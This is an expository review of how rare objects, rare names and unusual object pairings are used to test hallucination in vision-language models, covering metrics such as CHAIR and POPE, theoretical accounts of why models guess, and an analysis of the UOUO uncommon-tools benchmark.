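# Rare objects and unusual word combinations as tests of hallucination in multimodal models

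## Hallucination, training data and the kinds of rarity

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence system that works with more than one type of data, usually images and text. Vision-language models take images and text together, such as a photograph and a question about it. Most answer in text, but models like OpenAI's CLIP only score how well an image and a text match. Researchers call a model's output a hallucination when it states something the image does not support, such as that there is a dog in a photograph without one.

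Multimodal models learn from very large collections of images and captions, mostly from the web, in which a few things appear constantly and most things hardly ever. The many rarely seen categories are called the long tail. An input of a kind that was absent or very rare in training is "out-of-distribution", and any difference between training and test inputs is a "distribution shift". Test builders often suspect that models hallucinate more under these conditions, so they write tests around specialist tools, obscure species, odd pairs of nouns or objects in strange places. A bad score on one of these tests may come from rarity, or from something that tends to accompany it, such as close look-alikes, faulty labels or flaws in computer-generated pictures. Telling these causes apart depends on what the builders counted as an error and what they counted as rare.

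### How a model reads an image

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical multimodal model as having three modules. A vision encoder turns the image into features, which are lists of numbers. A connector converts the features into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens for words and word fragments that a language model normally processes. The language model receives the visual tokens and the question tokens as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer is the product, over its tokens, of P(next token | answer so far, visual tokens, question tokens).

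Training usually has three stages. The model first learns to predict captions from images, then to follow instructions about images, and finally to favour answers that people or other AI systems have rated higher, for example because they contain fewer hallucinations. Both the image and the preceding text influence each word the model generates, but nothing in this basic design checks the word against the image afterwards.

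### Three errors under one name

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, define hallucination broadly, as any inconsistency between the output and either the input or established knowledge about the world. They divide conflicts with the image into three levels. The object level covers the type, number and location of objects, the attribute level covers properties such as colour and shape, and the scene level covers relations between objects and the scene as a whole.

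Tests with rare objects need a finer division, because the object level groups largely unrelated failures. A model can report an absent object, such as a bench. It can give a present object the wrong name, as in the survey's example of apples described as peaches. Or it can name the object correctly but give it a wrong attribute, such as calling a round clock square. The model invents an object only in the first case. Someone who calls an unfamiliar snake by another snake's name has seen that a snake is there, and the mistake may come more from a lack of knowledge than from poor sight. Chen and colleagues' scheme classifies wrong names inconsistently. It counts the peaches as a conflict with the image, but counts mistaking the Louvre's pyramid for the Egyptian pyramids as a conflict with world knowledge, though in both cases the model misnames something in plain view.

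The form of the question can also change how an error is classified. A model asked to name the snake in a photograph of a night snake may answer "rattlesnake", which counts as a wrong name. If the question about the same photograph is "Is there a rattlesnake in the image?", a "yes" counts as reporting an object that is absent.

### Four kinds of rarity

The simplest kind of rarity is a rare object. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of the night snake, one of the least frequent of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. CLIP's average accuracy across all the categories was as high as 80%, but its accuracy on the night snake was under 10%.

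A common object can also have a rare name. In LAION, a public dataset of web images and captions, "ATM" is ten times as frequent as "cash machine". Parashar and colleagues replaced the category names in several benchmarks with their most frequent synonyms and kept the same pictures. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6% on a set of flower photographs, but only from 62.9% to 63.6% on ImageNet. So some of the errors that seemed to come from unfamiliarity with rare flowers were due to their less common names, and a test that uses only one name per object cannot distinguish the two causes.

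A rare combination consists of common objects that seldom appear together, such as a toothbrush lying on a surfboard. This is compositional rarity, which researchers usually measure by co-occurrence, the number of images in a dataset that contain both objects. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested captioning models on a split of the data in which no pair of objects from the training captions appeared in the test set. For one model, TopDown, the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% on the ordinary test to 11.3% on this one. When the researchers instead withheld certain objects from training altogether, the share was 12.1%. These were small, early captioning systems, and the one model that did better on the new pairs relied on an object detector that had already seen the test images.

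Last, a common object can appear in a setting where it is rarely seen, such as a bed in a bathroom. This overlaps with rare combinations, since the bed also appears with a toilet. But a setting can be unusual even if the object appears alone, as with a bed on an empty beach.

### Counting false objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced the oldest measure still in wide use, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions:

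- CHAIR per object = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR per sentence = sentences with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Lower is better for both scores. In their example, a photograph shows a woman on the phone, and one model's caption describes her as talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, although the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is therefore false, so it scores 0.33 per object and 1.00 per sentence. A second model's caption describes her only as talking on a cell phone and scores zero on both. Together, the two captions would score 1/5, or 0.20, per object and 1/2, or 0.50, per sentence.

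The original method counts a word as an object if it matches one of the 80 categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labelled objects. A synonym list maps "player" to "person", and a rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The method determines which objects are really in an image from both the labels and the captions written by people, because either source alone omits some objects and makes correct captions look false.

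CHAIR's reliance on a fixed object list is a serious limit for rare objects. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) points out that CHAIR needs a pre-defined set of categories to recognise objects in text. COCO has no category for snakes, so a caption could invent a snake, or call a night snake a rattlesnake, without affecting its score. CHAIR also doesn't distinguish between misnaming an object and inventing one. When TopDown called a black and white animal a "cat", CHAIR counted a hallucinated cat, just as it would have if no animal had been there. Wrong attributes don't affect the score.

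CHAIR scores also depend on the instruction. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, prompted the model LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second prompt produced longer captions, and the score rose from 10.5% to 18.8% per object and from 32.7% to 62.7% per sentence. A model can also improve its score by mentioning very little, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall beside CHAIR. Recall is the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, applying it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens. Scores from such long texts are hardly comparable with those from one-line captions.

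### Asking yes or no

Li and colleagues proposed a different measure, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which tests models with direct questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They wrote six questions for each of 500 COCO images, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often accompany the objects in the picture ("adversarial"). Later tests of co-occurrence refine this contrast. POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's labels, some of which turned out to be wrong.

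The usual scores come from four counts. A true positive is a "yes" about a present object, and a false positive is a "yes" about an absent one. A true negative is a "no" about an absent object, and a false negative is a "no" about a present one. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right, and recall is the share of present objects that get a "yes". F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

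Suppose the photograph of the woman shows a person, a phone and a handbag, and the three absent objects are a bench, a dog and a car. A cautious model misses the handbag and gets everything else right. Its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, its precision 100%, its recall 67% and its F1 80%. A model that always answers "yes" has 50% accuracy, 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 67%. Its recall is higher than the cautious model's, and its F1 is higher than the roughly 50% expected from a coin toss, even though its answers don't depend on the picture. Its false-positive rate, the share of absent objects it reports as present, is 100%, compared with zero for the cautious model.

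This case arose in 2023, when Li and colleagues ran both measures on the same models. The table gives their results in percent, from adversarial questions for POPE and the short-caption prompt for CHAIR.

| | MultiModal-GPT | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 100.00 | 99.10 | 66.67 | 68.97 |
| Accuracy | 50.00 | 50.77 | 66.60 | 74.37 |
| Recall | 100.00 | 99.87 | 83.27 | 93.33 |
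| F1 | 66.67 | 66.98 | 71.37 | 78.45 |
| CHAIR per object | 11.1 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| CHAIR per sentence | 15.0 | 32.7 | 9.5 | 3.7 |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every polling question, yet it scored less than five points below MiniGPT-4 on F1, which Li and colleagues treat as the main score. On accuracy, the gap was over sixteen points. MultiModal-GPT and LLaVA had nearly the same polling results, but LLaVA put false objects into more than twice as many captions. Answering "yes" too often and inventing things in free description seem to be partly separate faults.

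Li and colleagues see it as a strength of POPE that rewording the question hardly changes the result. Over four wordings, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78, compared with 3.22 for its CHAIR score per object. I would not rely on this, since all four F1 values are within two points of what a model would score by always answering "yes". Their better check compared answers with captions for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, whose answers are more evenly split between "yes" and "no". InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects for which it had answered "no", and MiniGPT-4's mentioned only 5 of 1,445.

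The balance of questions also affects scores. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE, but adds a set from Pascal VOC, an image collection with 20 object categories, that has one present object for every three absent ones. A model that always answered "yes" would get 25% accuracy and an F1 of 40% on this set, much lower than on POPE, only because the mix of questions is different.

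### Estimating what a model has seen

Test builders should know how often an input occurs in a model's training data before they call it rare. That data is secret for most leading models, so they use stand-ins for that frequency.

One way to estimate how rare a concept is in training data is to count how often it appears in public datasets. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted 4,029 concepts in five such datasets. They searched the captions for each concept, ran an automatic tagger over the images, and kept the cases where both methods found it. The 290 least frequent concepts, among them eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, became a test set called "Let It Wag!". The argument for applying these counts to private datasets is that concept frequencies are similar across public ones, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between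 pairs. However, the three weakest correlations all involve LAION-400M, the largest of the datasets compared. Parashar and colleagues add some indirect support, since they found that CLIP and another model trained on private data do badly on much the same ImageNet categories as models trained on LAION.

The counts contain errors. Udandarao and colleagues split a name of several words into single words and look for captions that contain them all, so "a snake crossing the road at night" would match "night snake". This inflates the counts for compound names, which many rare things have, although the image tagger may remove some false matches. The image and caption had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Parashar and colleagues count only captions, so they miss things that appear in an image but not in its caption. They have one language model list synonyms and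 another discard captions that use a name in a different sense, such as "tiger" in reference to a tiger shark or Tiger Woods. They tuned this filter until more than 85% of the captions it kept in a small sample were correct, but acknowledge that they cannot measure its accuracy on the whole dataset.

Word frequency in books is a less direct proxy for how often a concept appears in training data. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, used it because they could not access the training data of the models they studied. They compared the frequency of 11 emotion names in Google Books with how well two models recognised each emotion in 495 videos, 45 per emotion. The correlation between English word frequency and F1 was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL. Gemini scored 0.60 on happiness and 0.26 on disappointment.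 The mistakes were also mostly in one direction, with models labelling disappointment as sadness but almost never sadness as disappointment. The researchers interpreted this as models defaulting to common labels, since they would expect resemblance alone to cause confusion in both directions.

Eleven emotions are few data points, and Agarwal and colleagues call the book counts a "correlative, non-causal, proxy". They also cite the correlation with error rates as support for using book counts at all, which is circular if the counts are then used to explain the errors. Disappointment may simply be harder to see on a face than happiness. Their stronger evidence is that Qwen2.5-VL did better on the rare emotions after they retrained it on equal numbers of videos per emotion. However, the study covers wrong names for visible expressions and has no bearing on absent objects. Book counts have further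 problems when applied to objects. Words with several meanings look too common, which the researchers note about their Chinese counts, and frequency in print need not match frequency in photographs, since a common word such as "justice" may refer to very little that can be photographed.

The easiest substitute is to ask a language model which objects are rare. None of the three frequency studies tests this directly, but Parashar and colleagues' use of language models for smaller tasks suggests some of the risks. When asked for synonyms of "tiger", ChatGPT offered "big cat", which is easy to confuse with a tabby. For "samoyed", the dog breed, they had to choose the definition carefully because another in their source described a people of northwestern Siberia. A language model also can't look up how often an object appeared in its training images. Its answer probably reflects how people write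 about objects, and it is least likely to list those that rarely appeared in its training text.

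## Why unfamiliar inputs could lead to false answers

Models recognise common things better than rare ones, and the relation is fairly regular. When Udandarao and colleagues compared their frequency counts with the performance of CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Every tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points. Going from 100 to 1,000 photographs of wormsnakes would help as much as going from 100,000 to a million photographs of dogs. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million samples most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million, so near-copies of the test images don't explain it. On the rare concepts of "Let It Wag!", CLIP models were up to 20 points less accurate than on ImageNet, though the gap was smaller for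 larger models.

These 2024 results measure accuracy and cover only wrong names, because CLIP picks from a list and can't invent an object. They also don't explain why rare things cause errors. A model may have to guess, may rely too much on what is common, or may have learned the rare thing badly. A strange image may also set off internal activity that has little to do with its content. Each of these causes would produce a somewhat different pattern of mistakes.

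### Forced guessing

The best-known theoretical argument is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). Its theorem applies to text models that have only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. It covers arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It excludes arithmetic and other systematic facts because a model can learn the rules behind them.

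The theorem uses a special sense of calibration. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training data, the model then obeys this bound:

hallucination rate ≥ once-seen rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible false ones) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the once-seen rate is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. Miscalibration is how far the model is from perfect calibration.

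Suppose the training data consists of ten lunch records. One lunch appears in four of them, another in three, and three more appear once each. Three of the ten records describe a lunch seen only once, so the once-seen rate is 30%. Statisticians have long used this rate, known as the Good-Turing estimate, as the probability that the next record will contain something new, since many facts that appear only once suggest that many others have not appeared yet. A calibrated model should therefore devote about 30% of its output to lunches absent from its training data. Nearly all of that 30% is false, because almost all conceivable lunches never happened and the model cannot tell which ones did.

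Ten records are too few for the bound to be useful, because the last term it subtracts is 7/√10, or about 2.2. With a million records, 300,000 lunches that appear only once, and a million possible false lunches for every true one, the bound is 0.3 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 29%, minus any miscalibration.

The proof rests on four main assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact.
- The training documents contain no falsehoods.
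- Possible false statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Among the statements absent from training, none is much more likely to be true than the others.

*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, states the last assumption more plainly: the model has no reliable signal for separating facts from falsehoods outside its training text. The proof also assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world and that the model writes without a prompt.

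Experiments with text support the general relation. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple language models on 10,000 film records and varied how often each record was repeated. As the once-seen rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller increase is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose. The researchers then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some of the training examples. Repeating as few as 5% of them cut hallucination by up to 40%.

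The theorem's implications for images are less clear. Kalai and Vempala remark that out-of-distribution prompts can lead to significantly more hallucination. Their example is a request to complete a sentence naming the 15 elves of San Salami, which has no true completion. But they support the remark only by arguing that every model has some worst prompt and that a user could send nothing else. They did not measure the effect of rarity. They also point out that a prompt containing the facts can make hallucination unnecessary, and that there is no clear statistical reason why a model must make false statements about a source it has been given, because checking against the source could filter them out.

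A photograph is such a source. A model can check whether it contains a bench by looking, so the bound gives no reason to expect invented benches. But a photograph of a night snake doesn't show what people call the animal. The model has to learn the name from training, as it would someone's birthday or what they ate for lunch. So if the argument carries over to images at all, it applies more to misnaming objects than to inventing absent ones. Even for names, the argument applies only loosely, because the theorem assumes that all unseen statements are about equally likely, whereas a model that recognises a snake can rule out most names.

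The bound also has limited relevance to finished products, since the later stages of training can reduce both hallucination and calibration. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They attribute the false answers that remain after those later stages to how tests are scored. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a name has a 30% chance of being right, a model can expect 0.3 points for giving it and none for abstaining, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

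They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the 30% guess has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4 points, and abstaining is better. If guessing causes errors on rare objects, this kind of scoring should reduce those errors, at least in models with reliable confidence estimates. WorldVQA, one of the cases below, measures how reliable those estimates are for rare entities.

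Yes-or-no tests such as POPE don't let a model abstain, so it has to guess when it is uncertain. A model that guessed at random would say "yes" to half of the absent objects, so a higher false-positive rate needs some further cause.

### When the prior outweighs the image

A model could also go wrong without being short of evidence. Its prior, meaning what it expects before it weighs the image, may be strong enough to override what the image shows. Bayes' rule describes how the two should combine:

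odds after seeing the image = odds before × strength of the evidence in the image

Suppose rattlesnakes are 1,000 times as frequent in the training data as night snakes, and a photograph of a night snake shows features that are 50 times as likely in a night snake as in a rattlesnake. The odds in favour of the rattlesnake are still 1,000/50, or 20 to 1. The model gives the wrong name with about 95% confidence, although the picture clearly favours the right one. The answer would change only if the features were more than 1,000 times as likely in a night snake.

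This answer is reasonable if the two snakes appear in the same proportions as in training, because 20 of every 21 photographs that look like this one would show a rattlesnake. It becomes a bad answer when a test contains equal numbers of both species, as tests of rare objects often do. The two species are then equally likely before the photograph is considered, and the same features make the night snake 50 times as likely as the rattlesnake, a probability of 98%. This distribution shift is enough to cause the error, even though it changes only how often each animal appears and not how it looks.

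Neural networks don't explicitly carry out this calculation, but training pushes their outputs towards the frequencies in the data. Models should therefore mistake a rare thing for its common look-alike more often than the reverse. The one-sided confusions that Agarwal and colleagues found between emotions fit this pattern. RareBench, a later case, tests image generators for the same bias towards common things.

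A prior about what belongs in a scene can also lead a model to report objects that aren't there. Suppose 95% of the training photographs with plates and cutlery also show a table, so the prior odds of a table are 19 to 1. If the evidence in a picnic photograph is 5 to 1 against a table, the combined odds still favor one by 3.8 to 1. This error comes from a familiar arrangement of common objects and doesn't involve rare ones.

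### Names learned from too few pictures

In the snake example, the model had good evidence but discounted it. With very few training examples, the evidence itself may be poor. CLIP learns to match each image in a batch to its own caption better than to the others, and it can use any visible feature that helps. If the only ten photographs of wormsnakes all show brown leaves, the leaves are as useful as the snake for identifying the caption, so CLIP partly associates the name with leaf litter. If there were ten thousand photographs of wormsnakes in gardens, hands and glass tanks, only the snake would appear in all of them.

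Such a model should fail to recognise a wormsnake on a kitchen floor, and it may report one in a picture of leaves where there is no snake. The prior doesn't predict the second error, because it makes the model less likely to report rare objects.

Common objects may also depend on their usual company. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this in what is probably the most relevant follow-up to the work on single concepts. They wanted to separate rare pairs from rare objects, so they measured pointwise mutual information (PMI):

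PMI = log[P(both words in a caption) ÷ (P(first word) × P(second word))]

PMI is zero when two words appear together exactly as often as chance would predict. If 1,000 of a million captions mention a broom and 10,000 mention a floor, chance alone would put both words in 10 captions. If 100 captions contain both, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 10 and the PMI is positive, and if only one does, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is negative. Brooms are mentioned equally often in both cases. Qu and Xie also left out every word that appeared in 10,000 captions or fewer, so their concepts were not rare.

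Researchers had an image generator draw 200,000 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet object and something else, and asked a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M to name the ImageNet object. They compared its accuracy with each pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest, and the correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. Using a larger model hardly reduced the gap, which was 14.8 points in the smallest of four models and 13.4 in the largest.

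Using generated pictures is a weakness of this design, because an image generator may draw unusual pairs less clearly. Qu and Xie report that the pictures looked realistic even for such pairs, and they ran a second test that is less open to this objection. They pasted a small picture of another object, no more than a tenth of the size of the original, onto real ImageNet photographs. Although the main object was now real, CLIP still scored about 10 points lower on the least usual pairs than on the most usual ones, with a correlation of 0.75. Further training on edited photographs cut this gap to one point but made little difference on the generated images, so the two tests probably measure partly different weaknesses.

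These losses could come from a prior over pairs, or from CLIP having learned names together with their usual surroundings. The experiments don't separate these two explanations. A prior over single names can't explain the losses, because PMI already corrects for how common each object is. The errors are again wrong names from a fixed list.

Qu and Xie also studied LLaVA, which writes its answers. Its accuracy on two sets of questions about images correlated with PMI at 0.70 and 0.62, though these pairs came from the words of the question and answer rather than the objects in the picture. More relevant to hallucination, LLaVA tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned things that often go together, whether or not "yes" was correct. This is what we would expect from the table example. Unusual pairs can therefore lower accuracy in one test while common pairs produce more false positives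 in another.

### Internal activity without support in the input

Perhaps an unfamiliar input disturbs the model more generally, so that it starts to process things that aren't there. Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for this inside the models in *From Noise to Narrative*. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, which the researchers call concepts. Only a few of these are active at a time.

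In one experiment, researchers fed a CLIP model 1.3 million images of random noise and trained autoencoders to extract concepts from the resulting activity. They then ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through the model to see which ones activated each concept most. Many concepts responded to photographs of closely related things, although the autoencoders had been trained only on activity from noise. For some concepts, adding the concept to the model's activity while it processed 32 unrelated photographs changed the predicted label of all 32 to that concept.

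In another experiment, Suresh and colleagues cut photographs into small squares and shuffled them. At the layer where the effect was largest, the finest shuffling activated 38 more concepts than the intact photographs did. In a text model, shuffling text word by word activated 81 more concepts than intact text did. The researchers conclude that models impose structure on inputs that have little. But part of the increase may come from the autoencoders used to measure it. They learned from normal images and text, and may need more features to describe unfamiliar kinds of activity.

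Only their last experiment measured hallucination, and it involved no images. Gemma 2B, a small language model, summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate model scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The concepts active while Gemma read an article predicted whether its summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching off the ten most predictive concepts lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of this drop may be regression to the mean, because summaries picked for their high scores are likely to score lower after almost any change.

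The study shows extra internal activity for degraded images and a link between internal activity and hallucination in text, but nobody has shown that the extra activity for degraded images is linked to hallucination. The degraded images, which were noise or shuffled squares, are also very different from a sharp photograph of an obscure tool, which has all the structure of a normal image.

Korun (2026), in *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, tested something closer to rare combinations, though only in text. He gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 15 openings built from technical terms that had almost certainly never appeared together in its training data, such as "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene". For comparison, he also used 15 vague openings and 15 ambiguous ones. The model continued each opening for 60 tokens, and Korun repeated the procedure 20 times. He had predicted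 that the novel combinations would produce tokens far from every cluster of related meanings in the model's internal space.

This effect did not reliably appear. Korun looked at the fixed vectors that represent each token in GPT-2's vocabulary and found that the novel openings differed significantly in this respect from the vague ones in 7 of 20 runs and from the ambiguous ones in 3. He had expected the clearest signs in the activity that produced the tokens, but an overall comparison of the three groups there was never significant. The internal states remained more than 99% similar to those for ordinary text.

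The novel openings did differ in vector length. Their continuations used tokens with longer fixed vectors in all 20 runs, and the difference from the ambiguous openings was significant in 18. Korun attributes this to the model choosing rarer words. The vectors in the model's internal activity were shorter in 19 runs, but significantly so in no more than 4. He acknowledges that the effect may come from the rare or made-up words in the openings and not from the new combinations. He also didn't check whether the continuations were false. The experiment gives little support to the idea that novel combinations put a model into a distinct internal state, and none to the idea that such a state causes hallucination.

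### Where the predictions differ

All four explanations predict more errors on rare objects, so a low score on a rare-object test doesn't distinguish between them. The kind of error and the results on common objects are more informative. The table lists what each explanation would predict if it were the only cause.

| Explanation | Rare object in the image | Absent object | Two common objects, seldom paired |
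|---|---|---|---|
| Forced guessing | Wrong names, fewer if abstaining earns more than a wrong answer | Errors when the image is unclear, with no lean towards "yes" | Little trouble |
| Strong prior | The name of a more common look-alike | False "yes" for common objects that usually belong in the scene | Little trouble in naming either one |
| Weak representation | Errors mostly outside the object's usual surroundings | False "yes" for a rare object in its usual surroundings | Some trouble, if common names also depend on usual company |
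| Unsupported activity | Names with little connection to the image | False "yes" for unrelated objects, more often in stranger images | Trouble if the pair makes the image strange enough |

The last column gives the clearest test of the prior. A toothbrush and a surfboard are both common, so a model that favours frequent names should misname a night snake but have no difficulty with a toothbrush on a surfboard. Qu and Xie's results already count against this simple version of the prior for CLIP. A prior over whole scenes could still explain them. Such a prior should cause the most false positives in familiar scenes that lack one expected object, whereas unsupported activity should cause the most in strange scenes.

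## Specialist tools as test objects: the UOUO benchmark

UOUO, short for "Uncontextualized Uncommon Objects", tests whether vision-language models can pick out specialist equipment such as slab tongs or a coal centrifuge. In *UOUO*, Pi, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare large models with small ones, which they defined as having fewer than 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Small models often seemed to match large ones on popular benchmarks, but many of those benchmarks take their pictures from COCO, which has 80 categories, so a model that knew little about rare things could still do well on them.

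### From a list of industries to a test image

The researchers started from Wikipedia's page on manufacturing, which lists sub-sectors from aquaculture to typesetting. For each sub-sector, they had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo list 50 objects or tools that experts need and the general public hardly knows. They then collected the top 50 Google image results for each name, which gave them 956,167 images in 27,926 categories.

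Perhaps a fifth of these images were irrelevant. The team cleaned 500 categories by hand. They removed categories whose pictures looked too different from each other and categories that were collections of things, such as a tool kit. They also removed individual pictures that were cluttered, showed only part of the object or were drawings. They then used these 500 categories to train a classifier that cleaned the rest. For each picture, the classifier used the CLIP embedding, which is the list of numbers CLIP produces for an image or a text, and measures of how closely the picture resembled the category's name and the other pictures in that category. It agreed with human labels on 87.5% of the pictures held out from its training. After cleaning, 678,535 images in 25,864 categories remained, about 26 per category.

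Next, an automatic tool removed the backgrounds so that models couldn't rely on an object's usual surroundings, such as the sand, concrete and bricks around a bulldozer. This also removes clues to size that people would use, so a metal scribe (a small marking tool) can appear as large as an ore skip (a mining container). Pi and colleagues report no scores for pictures with their backgrounds intact, so the effect of this step is unknown.

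Each test image has four of these cut-out objects, all from different categories, in the corners of an 800 by 800 pixel canvas. The model must give the position of one named object. A model that picked a corner at random would be right 25% of the time.

### How the test finds look-alikes

The other three objects on the canvas are distractors. In one version of the test they come from random categories, and in the other from categories that resemble the target's. Pi and colleagues measured resemblance with Maximum Mean Discrepancy (MMD), which compares two groups of embeddings. If x and y are the embeddings of all the pictures in two categories, then:

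MMD(x, y) = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

k(x, y) = the average, over all pairs of one picture from x and one from y, of exp(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

The kernel k is an average similarity. It is 1 if all the pictures have the same embedding and falls as they move apart. The width σ sets how fast it falls. MMD is therefore small when pictures from different categories are about as similar as pictures from the same category. (Strictly, this formula gives the square of MMD, but the ranking of categories is the same.)

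Pi and colleagues set σ to 10, which is very wide for this purpose. Users of CLIP normally scale its embeddings to length one, though the paper doesn't state whether its researchers did. The squared distance between two such vectors is always between 0 and 4, as *M3-Score* (2026) notes for a similar measure. Since 2σ² is 200, the exponent is never below −0.02. In this range, exp(−t) is almost exactly 1 − t. The squared distance between two vectors of length one also equals 2 minus twice their dot product, a measure of how far they point in the same direction. If A and B are the average embeddings of the two categories, the average dot product over all pairs is simply A·B. This gives:

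k(x, y) ≈ 1 − (2 − 2A·B) ÷ 200 = 0.99 + A·B ÷ 100

MMD(x, y) ≈ (A·A + B·B − 2A·B) ÷ 100 = (distance between A and B)² ÷ 100

So the method is nearly the same as comparing category averages. Suppose A·A is 0.80 and B·B is 0.78. If A·B is 0.75, the MMD is about 0.0008, and if A·B is 0.50, it is about 0.0058. The two categories would make much better distractors for each other in the first case.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026) prove the general result in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*. With a wide kernel, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the averages divided by σ², plus much smaller terms that reflect differences in how the pictures vary around those averages. Once the kernel is wide enough, widening it further only divides every distance by a larger number. This explains why Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), who also used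 CLIP embeddings with a kernel width of 10 to judge image generators in *Rethinking FID*, found that the width made little difference to the trends.

The method therefore selects categories that are similar on average, but the particular pictures on a canvas may look more or less alike than their categories do.

### Scores with random and similar distractors

The table gives the results for all nine models, from 2023 and 2024. Position accuracy is in percent. In a second task, the models had to give the coordinates of a box around the named object. The score for this task is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect box scores 1.

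| Model | Position, random | Position, similar | Drop in points | Box, random | Box, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1 | 67.8 | 20 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.7 | 66.5 | 23 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.9 | 63.3 | 17 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 83.2 | 57.5 | 26 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 77.7 | 52.2 | 26 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 75.1 | 49.2 | 26 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
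| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 73.0 | 43.5 | 29 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.5 | 41.6 | 28 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| CogVLM-19B | 60.2 | 42.8 | 17 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

Both tasks measure more than recognition. CogVLM has the lowest position accuracy with random distractors but the best boxes. Its average overlap of 0.69 means that at least 69% of its boxes touched the right object, but it named the right corner only 60% of the time, so it evidently found some objects without correctly stating where they were. The OpenAI models are better at stating positions than at drawing boxes. Latent Space's *GPT-5's Vision Checkup* reports that even GPT-5 drew poor boxes on another test, and suggests that OpenAI may not train its models on this task. Position accuracy is therefore the better measure of recognition for these models.

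Pi and colleagues put the drops at around 30% for many of the smaller models and regard them as "solid support" for the idea that small models know too little about rare objects. However, both columns use the same pool of uncommon objects and differ only in their distractors, so the drop measures the effect of similarity, not rarity. The drop also depends little on model size. All three LLaVA-1.6 models lost 26 points, although the largest has nearly five times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models did score higher overall, but the benchmark has no matched set of common objects, so their advantage may be just as great on objects like brooms and chairs.

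Look-alikes also lower accuracy on common objects. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, showed models photographs from ImageNet and offered four names for each. They chose the wrong names either at random or from the categories that another classifier most often confused with the right one. The confusable names lowered accuracy by 10–15% compared with the random ones, in a set that excluded most of the animal species only an expert could identify. The drops on UOUO are mostly larger, but rarity may not be the reason, because the models and pictures also differ.

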